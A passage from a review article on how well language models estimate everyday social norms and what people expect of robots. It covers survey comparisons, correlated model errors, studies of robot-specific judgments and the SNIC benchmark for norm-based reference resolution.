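| SNIC | Templates expanded 51 scenes to 9,000 | Judged the original scenes | Nobody separately checked the 9,000 |

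These checks catch many obvious errors, such as a norm that nobody holds. They are worse at catching omissions, because reviewers see only what the model proposed. Malle and colleagues' two studies also suggest that approving a norm is easier than thinking of one, so reviewers may find a model's norm acceptable even if they would never have come up with it themselves.

Research outside social norms suggests that language models favor themselves on benchmarks they help create. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts, translate them and score the translations. Each model ranked itself first. Claude ranked itself 0.55 places higher than the other models ranked it, and the gap for GPT-4.1 was 0.29. When a separate program did the scoring, so that a model could gain only from having written the texts, the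 advantage fell to 0.09 for Claude but only to 0.24 for GPT-4.1. Having people label the answers, as in NormBank, should therefore remove some of the bias, but perhaps not all. The effect was strongest in languages with little training text, so it may be weaker for norms written in English.

*Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally do better on tests they generated themselves. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of software version rules, found no significant advantage of this kind, but with only 60 questions from each family, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Gemini did about 14 points worse on questions from its own family. GPT-4.1 did 10 points better on questions from its own family, which could be chance or a real bias.

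Researchers could run the same comparison on norms by scoring each model separately on the items it helped to write and on items from other sources. The RobotEQ-video benchmark would allow a related test because it contains 1,218 synthetic videos and 928 real ones (*How to Learn from Videos through Recursive Self-Improvement for Socially Proactive Intelligence?*, 2026). If a model did much better on the synthetic videos, its overall score would probably overstate how well it would do in a real home.

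## How closely models match average human judgments of everyday behavior

Researchers can avoid grading models against other models by asking several hundred people how appropriate some everyday behaviors are and comparing their ratings with a language model's. A group in Sweden has done this several times since 2025. In its first test, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average American rating than any of the 555 Americans who supplied the ratings. This is easier than it sounds, because the comparison counts a person's disagreement with the average as error.

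### Measuring agreement

Suppose four people rate four things a passenger might do on a bus, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and a model estimates the average rating for each.

| | Talk | Eat | Sing | Shout | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.8 |
| Carla | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.6 |
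| Dev | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Average of the four | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Model | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between a person's or model's ratings and the group's averages, regardless of direction. The model's estimates are off by 1, 1, 2 and 0 points, so its error is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 point.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the behaviors. It is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of behaviors and d is the difference between a behavior's positions in the two lists. Eating and singing are swapped in the model's list, so each is one place out, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8.

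The model has the smallest error, although Ada put the behaviors in the right order and the model didn't. This is because the people disagree with each other. Two of them gave eating an 8 and two gave it a 2, so all four are 3 points away from the average of 5, while the model's answer of 4 is only 1 point away. A person's error includes the distance between their own view and the group's, so a predictor that stays near the average on each item can have a smaller error than most individuals without knowing more about norms than they do. Even someone who answered 4.25 every time, the average of all sixteen ratings, would have an error of 2.25, which is lower than Carla's. Giving the same answer every time doesn't help with rank correlation, because it doesn't put the behaviors in any order.

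The studies below report the ordinary correlation, or its square, R², which use the ratings rather than their ranks. R² is the share of the variation in the human averages explained by a straight-line fit to the model's estimates. Like rank correlation, it doesn't penalize a model whose ratings are all two points too low. A robot that takes only actions rated above a certain threshold would behave quite differently with such a model, so its designer also needs to know how far the model's ratings are from the human averages.

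### GPT-4.5 and 555 Americans

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) pairs 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or playing cards in church. In January 2023, the researchers recruited 555 people in the United States online, balancing the sample by gender, age, political views and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9.

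The researchers asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating using up to two decimal places. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They then calculated how far each model's and each participant's ratings were from the human averages. They tested only GPT-4.5 in the first study, in May 2025, and three other models in August.

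| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column corrects for the small disadvantage participants had because they could answer only in whole numbers. With rounding, two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5. The researchers also compared each participant with each model on only the scenarios that participant had rated, and the results were similar.

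GPT-4.5's estimates had an R² of 0.89 with the human averages. GPT-5's estimates had a larger error but better reflected which behaviors people find more appropriate, with an R² of 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 had an R² of 0.82, and its answers clustered at a few values such as 4.25 and 7.85. The human averages are uncertain, typically by about 0.3 points, so some of each model's error comes from noise in the survey.

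The models might have memorized some of the human ratings, which appear to come from a survey reported in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023). The survey was public well before the models were released. But GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while the human average was 7.7. A model that had memorized the survey wouldn't make that mistake, though GPT-4.5 might still have learned the general pattern of the results.

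### Whether the comparison was fair to people

The mathematician Olle Häggström praised the study in a blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), and called the game rigged in favor of humans, since what people say defines the right answer. That is true of people as a group, but the rules put individual participants at a disadvantage. The model had to estimate an average, while participants gave their own ratings and lost points when their opinions differed from other people's. Suppose Ben sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus but knows that many passengers hate it. He would answer 6 if asked for his own view and perhaps 3 if asked to guess the average. The study would record the 6 and count him as inaccurate.

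Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They defend the comparison by arguing that a person who rates appropriateness is reporting a shared norm as they perceive it, more than a personal preference. This argument has some merit, but people's own views can differ greatly from their beliefs about others' views, as they did in the survey of landlords.

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the American averages for the 555 scenarios. Six language models clearly outperformed the average person, so the models' advantage doesn't depend on people having answered a different question. However, beating the average person is a more modest result than beating nearly everyone. Even when estimating an average, people often gave extreme answers,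 as if each behavior were simply right or wrong. This made their estimates less accurate because averages are seldom extreme. If nine people give shouting on a bus a 0 and one gives it a 5, the average is 0.5.

### Why averaging helps people more than models

In the follow-up, averaging the people's estimates improved them greatly, while averaging the models' estimates barely helped. Averages that combined both were substantially better than either alone.

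Averaging cancels errors in different directions and leaves errors that everyone shares. The 2025 results contain examples of both. In this table, a negative number means the model rated the behavior as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | −4.7 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
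| Read in church | 6.4 | −3.7 | +1.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.6 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.0 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

Only GPT-4.5's rating of waving was far off, so averaging the four models' ratings removes most of the error. But all four rated mumbling at the movies at least 2 points too harshly, so their average is no more accurate than a typical model's rating.

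Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings of mumbling reflected its bad reputation in general, although it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. They think books and films may show more kissing in cinemas than other moviegoers would welcome. They suspect that people rated reading in church with hymns and prayers in mind, while the models' ratings reflected reading a novel. The researchers say these explanations are guesses. If the last one is right, the error comes partly from a vague description, and a model that could see the hymnbook might not make it.

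Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Survey noise explains a little of this correlation, because if the human average for a scenario happens to be too high, every model will seem too low. But with noise of about 0.3 points and typical errors of around 1 point, this effect would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the correlation must come from the models.

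A formula shows how much such overlap limits averaging. If the errors of n estimators all have the same typical size s, and any two estimators' errors have a correlation of r, then the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n).

Averaging more estimators reduces the error that is independent between them, but not the error they share. The four models' errors have a mean correlation of 0.49, so averaging the models should cut the typical error by about 21%, and averaging any number of similar models could cut it by no more than 30%. The average's error would be only about 10% lower than that of GPT-4.5, the best of the four. Asking the same model again helps even less, because its errors are similar from one run to the next. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.1, averaging a hundred people's judgments would cut the error by two thirds.

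*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. On 568 forecasting questions, it found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which is even more overlap than on social norms.

Overlapping training text is a likely cause, and *RAL2M* (2026) gives it as the reason that having models vote brings only small gains. It adds that several weaker models that make the same error can outvote a stronger model that is right. A single model's estimate is also already something like an average. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in the training text, the more likely a model is to accept it. On that view, each model already pools the opinions of many writers. Averaging it with a second model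 trained on much the same writers would add little, and both would lack whatever those writers left out.

Mixed groups do best because people and models make different kinds of errors. If the people's average and the models' average were each off by about 1 point, and their errors were unrelated, their midpoint would be off by about 0.7. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found the same pattern in a test of biased responses to news headlines. Groups of models soon stopped improving as they grew, while groups of people kept improving, and mixed groups eventually beat both.

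Averaging ratings from several models sometimes brings them closer to human judgments. In *StereoTales* (2026), models and people rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypical associations were, and the models' average matched people's ratings better than any single model did. Much of each model's disagreement with people was evidently specific to that model. Measuring how much models' errors overlap on a given task would help show whether combining them is useful there.

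### Newer models in 90 societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey used 150 scenarios, rated on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They compared each model's ratings with the average ratings in each society, and each respondent's ratings with the average of the other respondents there. The figures in the table are averages over the 90 societies.

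| Model | Correlation with a society's averages | Mean absolute error | Respondents with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.85 | 58% |

These results are much weaker than the American ones. GPT-5 beat 99% of the participants in 2025 but only 55% here, and its error is larger even though the scale is little more than half as long. The share of respondents a model beat also varied widely between societies, from 2% to 92% for GPT-5.4. Models also do poorly at the separate task of capturing the differences between societies.

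The correlations are still high, so the models mostly ordered behaviors by appropriateness as people in a society do. But all four models rated behaviors as less acceptable on average than people did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Their ratings were also too extreme, with a spread across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the human averages. Both errors were smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, which probably explains why it beat so many more respondents than GPT-5 did despite a lower correlation. The researchers warn against treating the figures as a ranking, because some of the models reasoned before answering and others didn't.

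A designer with some local ratings could correct much of the mismatch by raising all the model's ratings and narrowing their spread. Adjustments like this would not fix the rating for mumbling at the movies, because the model ranks that behavior wrongly relative to others.

### From ratings to robots

These studies show that language models contain a great deal of information about which everyday behaviors Americans find appropriate. But a robot with such a model would not necessarily be able to behave appropriately, for several reasons.

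Each scenario describes one behavior in one place in a few words. It leaves out who else is there, what they are doing and whether anyone minds, all of which can reverse a norm. Some of the high correlation probably comes from easy contrasts, such as rating fighting in church as worse than talking in the park, but a robot usually has to choose between actions that are all more or less acceptable.

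A robot's software has to write the description that the model judges, and the wording may affect the judgment. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's significantly less closely, though the size of the drop varied by model. If the same is true of everyday norms, a model that agrees with people about "eating on a bus" might agree with them less when a robot's camera software describes the same behavior in different words.

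The scenarios are about people, and a norm that applies to a passenger may not apply to a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), for instance, participants generally judged divisions of money to be less appropriate when a language model made them than when a person did.

Averages also hide disagreement. In the bus example, a robot that handed out sandwiches because eating has an average rating of 5 would annoy half the passengers. Asking the model repeatedly won't reliably reveal such a split, because models' answers vary too little. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared how models and people judge norm violations and the reactions to them, and found that every model's answers varied less than people's.

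Norms also change over time. Eriksson and colleagues had their four models estimate American and other norms from twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with an older survey. Three of the models predicted the direction of change less accurately than a guess that every behavior had become more acceptable. Designers probably shouldn't rely on a model to detect when its estimate of a norm is out of date.

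Even a perfect estimate of human judgments doesn't guarantee good behavior. Häggström points out that the 2025 study tested knowledge of norms, not the inclination to follow them, and people break norms they know. A planner may likewise correctly rate an action as inappropriate when asked and still include it in its plan.

Shared errors matter more for robots than for people. Someone who thinks it rude to mumble in a cinema may occasionally glare at a neighbor, but if robot ushers in a thousand cinemas ran on models with the same mistaken view, they would all reprimand people for mumbling. Adding a second model wouldn't be much of a safeguard, since all four models tested in 2025 made this mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so using more accurate models may not help either.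 The success of mixed groups suggests it would be better to have a few dozen people estimate the norms that the robots will rely on most, and to investigate any large disagreement with the model.

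## Whether models know what people expect of robots in particular

Language models closely matched surveys about how appropriate it is for people to do things such as eat on a bus. A robot's designer also needs to know what people want a robot to do, which isn't always the same. A dinner guest should sit down and eat, but nobody expects this of a robot that brings in the plates. Other expectations may apply only to robots. People seldom announce that they are about to turn around, but someone working next to a heavy robot might well want a warning before it turns. Most of the text that models learn from is about human life, so it mainly covers what people should do.

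### How people judge machines differently

Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* says that people readily explain a robot's behavior by its beliefs and desires, as they would a person's. But people don't always judge robots and humans the same way. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) describes a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices another person. People blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, while the reverse was true for a robot.

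People judge a robot's rescue decisions partly by who was to blame for the accident, not only by how many lives the robot saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments on rescue decisions, with 3,752 participants in total. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident.

Household robots will rarely face such dilemmas. The experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* are closer to everyday life, although they involve software rather than robots. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated eleven ways of dividing £10 between a person and a recipient who has no say. Half read that the person chose the division, and half read that the person left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing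 the answer most common in their group, so the ratings reflect what they thought the shared norm was rather than their own opinions.

Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the eleven divisions less appropriate when the model made them, including the equal split and every division that favored the person it acted for. The differences were small. The largest, for giving the recipient £4, was just under a third of the distance between neighboring answers, such as "somewhat" and "very" appropriate.

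In the second experiment, the recipient could reject the offer, which left both sides with nothing. The 1,505 American participants found it about as appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer as for a person to do so. They found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half the money when it came from a model than when it came from a person, perhaps because such an offer was too generous at the expense of the person the model represented. When the offer was low, they made no clear distinction between models and people.

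So to predict these judgments, a language model would have to consider the machine's role and whose interests it serves, instead of rating everything a machine does slightly lower. If the pattern carries over to robots, people might object when a household robot gives the neighbors more than half of its owner's cake, even if they would think well of a flatmate who did the same.

What people expect of a robot can also depend on what they think it understands. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tried to trick a humanoid robot by moving a ball while it was looking away. About a fifth of the viewers explained the robot's behavior by saying it believed it was being deceived. These viewers were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. A survey item or prompt that mentions only "a robot" leaves out what people think the robot understands.

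Designers also have to decide which expectations to follow. Chen and Xie (2026) found that people may judge a human, an AI system in the same situation and the system's designers by different standards. They call the choice between these standards the alignment target problem. Designers would still have to make this choice even if a model predicted all three sets of judgments perfectly.

### Three robot studies repeated with language models

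The main test of whether models know what people expect of robots is now more than two years old. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same situations and scales that people had been given in three earlier studies, which had 186, 126 and 239 participants.

In the first study, people had watched 16 videos of a robot, many of which showed something going wrong. In one, the robot drives between two people who are talking, and they have to step back. Participants rated six ways the robot could respond from 1 to 5: apologizing, explaining why it happened, saying what is happening, saying what the robot will do next, asking for help, and continuing without comment. The models received a sentence or two describing each video.

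The other two studies, by Maartje de Graaf and Malle, used short descriptions of behavior, each in a version with a robot and a version with a human. In one, an older man with high blood pressure asks for a second cup of coffee, and his nurse gives him tea instead. Each participant judged either only robots or only humans, rating how desirable, intentional and surprising the behaviors were. One study reported behaviors that people judge similarly for robots and humans, and the other reported behaviors that they judge differently.

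The table shows the rank correlations between the models' and people's answers. The last three columns compare how much ratings change when a robot replaces the human.

| Model | How a robot should communicate | Judging behavior | Difference: intentional | Difference: desirable | Difference: surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
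| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.42 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| GPT-3 | – | −0.08 | – | – | −0.28 |

GPT-4 did much better than the other models at the first two tasks. Memorization probably doesn't explain this, since the data from the communication study weren't yet public and GPT-4 still reached 0.81 when the researchers reworded the behaviors. But no model's differences correlated strongly with people's. On desirability, the small LLaMA model had a higher correlation than GPT-4.

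The 0.83 is weaker evidence that models know what people expect of robots in particular than it seems, because it comes from behaviors that people judge similarly for robots and humans. A model could do well on them by applying what it had learned about humans. The communication study is better evidence because its participants judged only a robot. But even in that study, much of what people want from the robot, such as an apology after a mistake, is what they would want from a person.

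GPT-4 also gave higher ratings than people did. Its ratings for saying what is happening and for saying what the robot will do next were 1.8 points too high on average, on a five-point scale. A robot that spoke whenever the rating reached 4 would give a running commentary that most people don't want. For robot behavior, GPT-4's desirability ratings were 1.3 points too high on a scale from −5 to 5. For example, it overrated a robot tutor giving a student an A that lets her pass the semester.

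To correct for this, a designer would have to measure the error separately for each task, because newer models' ratings in the survey of 90 societies were too low rather than too high.

### Why a difference is harder to predict than a rating

A model can order behaviors correctly for both humans and robots and still fail to predict which ones people judge differently when a robot does them. The table illustrates this with invented desirability ratings for four of de Graaf and Malle's behaviors.

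| Behavior | People, human actor | People, robot actor | Difference | Model, human actor | Model, robot actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up a customer's files | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | +0.2 |
| Grab a fleeing thief's arm | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Give a patient tea instead of coffee | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Refuse a party guest another beer | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

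The model puts the four behaviors in the same order as people do, both for humans and for robots, so each of those rank correlations is 1. But the rank correlation for the differences between robot and human ratings is 0. People's ratings vary by five or six points across the behaviors, so an error of one or two points doesn't change the order. The differences vary by only two points, so errors of the same size do change their order.

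Subtracting one rating from the other removes what they have in common, such as the fact that backing up files is helpful, but keeps the errors in both. If people's average ratings are each uncertain by 0.5 points, and the errors are independent because different people judged robots and humans, the difference is uncertain by 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points. Even a model that predicted people's true opinions exactly wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 with differences measured this imprecisely.

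The study that looked at differences evidently also covered few behaviors, since GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.47 wasn't statistically significant. With twenty behaviors, for example, a measured correlation of 0.20 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. So the results for desirability and surprise are weak evidence of exactly how badly GPT-4 did.

Noise is only part of the explanation. Wachowiak and colleagues found that the models tended to give a behavior the same score whether a person or a robot performed it. A robot that relied on such a model would apply norms for people to itself. It might swap a patient's coffee for tea, as a good nurse would, whether or not patients accept this from a robot.

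### Step-by-step reasoning and video

Wachowiak and colleagues also tried adding "Let's think step-by-step" to GPT-4's prompts, which often improves answers to math and logic problems. The average correlation fell by 0.15 for communication, 0.12 for judging behavior and 0.24 for the differences. In the communication study, GPT-4 sometimes gave its score before its reasons, but the result was no better when the researchers told it to give reasons first. They suggest that these ratings depend on intuition, which logical steps don't improve. Many current models are trained extensively to reason before they answer, so the result may not apply to them.

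In the communication study, the researchers also gave about eight frames from each video and a transcript of what people and the robot said to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The average correlation fell to 0.57, from 0.82 with written descriptions. When asked to describe the videos, the model got only half of them right. It described an empty box as a successful grasp and missed that the robot had forced people to step out of its way. The written descriptions already included the important event in each video, but a robot has to identify that event itself.

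### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated these three studies with models from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether current models are better at distinguishing what people expect of robots from what they expect of humans. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot. The models took the robot's role and rated how the person seemed to feel about the conversation, and the researchers compared these ratings with what the people had reported.

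The models were fairly good at telling who had enjoyed the conversation, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.72. But all five overestimated people's satisfaction, interest and comfort on average, though they underestimated enjoyment. On a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated interest by only 0.2 points but comfort by 0.85.

The researchers measured comfort by asking people whether talking to the robot felt strange and reversing their answers. All five correlations for comfort were negative, from −0.44 to −0.67. Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort. That would be an understandable error for a model that has learned mostly about people, since someone who chats happily with another person is usually at ease, but someone can be fascinated by a robot and still find it strange to talk to.

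They also argue that the models lack access to the feelings they would need to judge strangeness. But a lack of information should produce correlations near zero, and these were strongly negative. Perhaps the people who talked most eagerly also found the experience strangest. A mix-up over the direction of the scale would produce the same pattern, and the average wouldn't reveal it because people's average comfort was 3.0, the middle of the scale. A small live test gives some independent support for the original finding. Four lab members talked with a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rated the conversation's strangeness at 3.5 on average, while the model rated it at 1.25.

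Kim and colleagues tested still newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in their simulated household. The models generally remembered what residents had told them but had more trouble working out what residents believed. These scores don't show whether the models know what people want from robots, because a language model drafted the criteria and human reviewers checked them, but nobody surveyed the public. The instructions also described the robot as a considerate member of the household, which may lead a model to apply the norms it has learned for people.

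In one episode, Theo asks the robot to keep a surprise wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, Aria. When Aria asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. Many people would forgive a friend for a white lie to protect the surprise, and they might or might not forgive a robot for the same lie. Researchers could find out by asking one group about a friend and another about a robot, as de Graaf and Malle did with their nurse.

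## Using norms to work out which object a person means

Norms affect what a request means as well as how a robot should carry it out. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks a robot to pass them a mug, and three are within reach, one clean and two with leftover coffee. All three fit the request, but the speaker almost certainly wants the clean one, because people avoid drinking from mugs that are dirty or that someone else has used. Abrams and colleagues give this example of norm-based reference resolution, their term for using a norm to work out which object a speaker means.

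The same request can refer to different objects when the task changes. If the speaker is clearing up after an event, it probably refers to the dirty mugs, even though the available objects are the same. Sometimes a norm only narrows the options. If someone who is washing up asks for "the mug", the norm rules out the clean one, but the person could mean either of the two dirty ones.

### The same two objects in different rooms

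Abrams and Scheutz (2022), in *Social Norms Guide Reference Resolution*, tested this effect on 50 people in the United States. Participants read eight short scenes, arranged in pairs that shared the same two objects. In one pair, a shoe and a spoon are on a table and someone says "remove it". In one scene, the table is in a dining room, dinner is about to be served, and somebody removes the shoe. 48 of the 50 participants agreed that this was the right object. In the other, the table is a worktable in a leather shop and an employee removes the spoon, and 41 agreed. Across all eight scenes, participants agreed with the choice of object about 90% of the time.

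The researchers asked whether the choice was correct because, in pilot tests, people who had to choose an object often picked the one they would have taken themselves. But a "yes" doesn't rule out the other object, since someone who would have accepted either the shoe or the spoon would still have said yes.

Abrams and Scheutz also tried three standard programs for linking pronouns to nouns, and two versions of GPT-3. The linking programs often linked "it" to both objects, and one identified the dinner as the thing to remove. One version of GPT-3 correctly chose a toothbrush over a magazine in a bathroom, but it also chose the toothbrush in a bookstore, where most people accepted the magazine.

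### From 120 scenes to 9,000

SNIC (Situated Norms in Context) is a much larger test of the same ability. Abrams and colleagues began by writing 120 scenes, each with a setting, a task, five to seven objects and a request that could refer to more than one of them. In one scene, a person who is cooking says "hand me the spatula". The scene includes three spatulas: a dirty shared one on the counter, a clean one that belongs to the speaker, and a dirty one in the sink that also belongs to the speaker. The norm is to cook with clean tools, so the expected answer is the clean spatula.

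Next, 210 people judged six scenes each, which gave nine or ten judgments per scene. They marked the object or objects they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept a scene only if the object they expected received the most votes or tied for the most. Only 51 of the 120 scenes (43%) met this condition, so another answer was evidently more popular in the other 69.

The table shows the seven norms and two norm conflicts behind the remaining scenes, and how often people's answers included the expected object.

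| Norm or conflict | Scenes kept | Chose only the expected object | Chose it along with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with clean kitchen items | 16 | 59% | 33% |
| When cleaning, clean what is dirty | 10 | 49% | 34% |
| Cook with clean tools | 6 | 58% | 25% |
| Don't serve with decorative items | 2 | 53% | 29% |
| Don't clean items that someone is using | 2 | 65% | 24% |
| When cleaning, deal with hazards first | 4 | 37% | 43% |
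| In general, deal with hazards first | 3 | 41% | 34% |
| Conflict: when tidying, hazards before dirty items | 3 | 37% | 44% |
| Conflict: when tidying a library, dirty items on the floor before books and other objects | 5 | 31% | 40% |
| All responses | 51 | 50% | 34% |

Finally, a program used templates to generate 1,000 scenes for each of the nine categories, changing the objects and settings but keeping properties such as "clean" and "dirty". This gave every category equal weight, regardless of how much evidence supported each one. The 1,000 scenes about decorative items are all based on two scenes and 17 human responses.

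### Three ways of presenting a scene

Abrams and colleagues gave twelve models the 9,000 scenes under three conditions:

1. the scene in ordinary English;
2. the scene with a logical form, which repeats the same facts in the programming language Prolog and gives each object its own label, in lines such as "property(obj2, clean)";
3. the scene and the logical form, together with a list of the norms.

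They also tested eleven of the models on the 51 original scenes, in English only. In the table, the number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Scene | Scene and logical form | Both, with norms listed | 51 original scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5% | 46.7% | 60.7% | 52.5% |
| Granite-3 8B | 47.8% | 46.1% | 70.0% | 39.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 40.6% | 37.6% | 70.9% | 52.9% |
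| Phi-3 14B | 53.6% | 51.5% | 77.1% | 58.8% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0% | 38.7% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.5% | 46.6% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 43.4% | 45.2% | 69.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.1% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% | – |
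| Average | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% | 53.1% |

The paper's text gives the first two averages as 44.2% and 44.1%, which differ slightly from the averages of the figures in its table. Either way, the logical form made almost no difference on average. Choosing an object at random would be right about 16% of the time, so nearly all the models did much better than guessing.

Listing the norms raised GPT-4.1's score from 59.6% to 99.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 51.4% to 93.6%. Of two small models, Phi-4 stayed at about 54%, and Llama-3 3B did worse than with the plain English scene.

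Abrams and colleagues conclude from these results that current models lack strong knowledge of implicit social norms, although they can follow such norms when given them. The researchers suggest that training texts seldom state these norms because the norms are too obvious. Few people write, for example, that you shouldn't use a stranger's toothbrush.

### Whether the models lack the norms

Another reason a model could fail this test is that the expected answer often isn't the only sensible one. Even in the 51 scenes that the researchers kept because people tended to agree with them, only half of people's responses named the expected object alone. Another 34% included it among others, and 16% left it out. If people had been allowed to choose only one object, they would have scored between 50% and 84%, depending on which object those who marked several would have picked. The models scored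 from 39% to 69% on the same scenes, so the best may have done about as well as people.

Agreement was especially low for the norms about what to deal with first. People chose the expected object and no other in 36% of responses to the hazard and library scenes, compared with 56% for the rest. People may not all share a norm about whether to pick up a dirty item or a book first in a library, so a model that picks the book may not lack knowledge of any norm.

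Abrams and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict. It ranges from −0.11 to 0.22 across the categories. They describe it in one place as agreement on whether to include the expected object and in another as agreement on the exact answer. If it measures the first, these low values are misleading. Suppose 90% of people include the expected object in every scene. Two of them will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but kappa will be 0, because chance predicts the same 82% when 90% of the answers are the same. The percentages in the table are better evidence of disagreement.

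The third condition doesn't test knowledge alone either, since the researchers listed the norms they had used to build the scenes. In one scene, for example, Jordan is cooking and one mug is clean, and the list includes the norm that you should use clean tools in a cooking task. A model can get the answer by matching the words "cooking" and "clean" in the scene to the same words in the list. The list also shows which consideration the researchers thought most important, so it would help a model that had learned every norm but couldn't determine which one decided the answer. GPT-4.1's 99.6% is agreement with the researchers' rules, and is much higher than the agreement people reached without the list.

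Some of the errors clearly have little to do with norms. Llama-3 3B got 67% of the original scenes right and 34% of the generated ones, but only 12% when the researchers added the logical form, which repeated the scene in Prolog. Repeating the scene wouldn't remove the model's knowledge that people cook with clean tools, so it probably couldn't handle the input.

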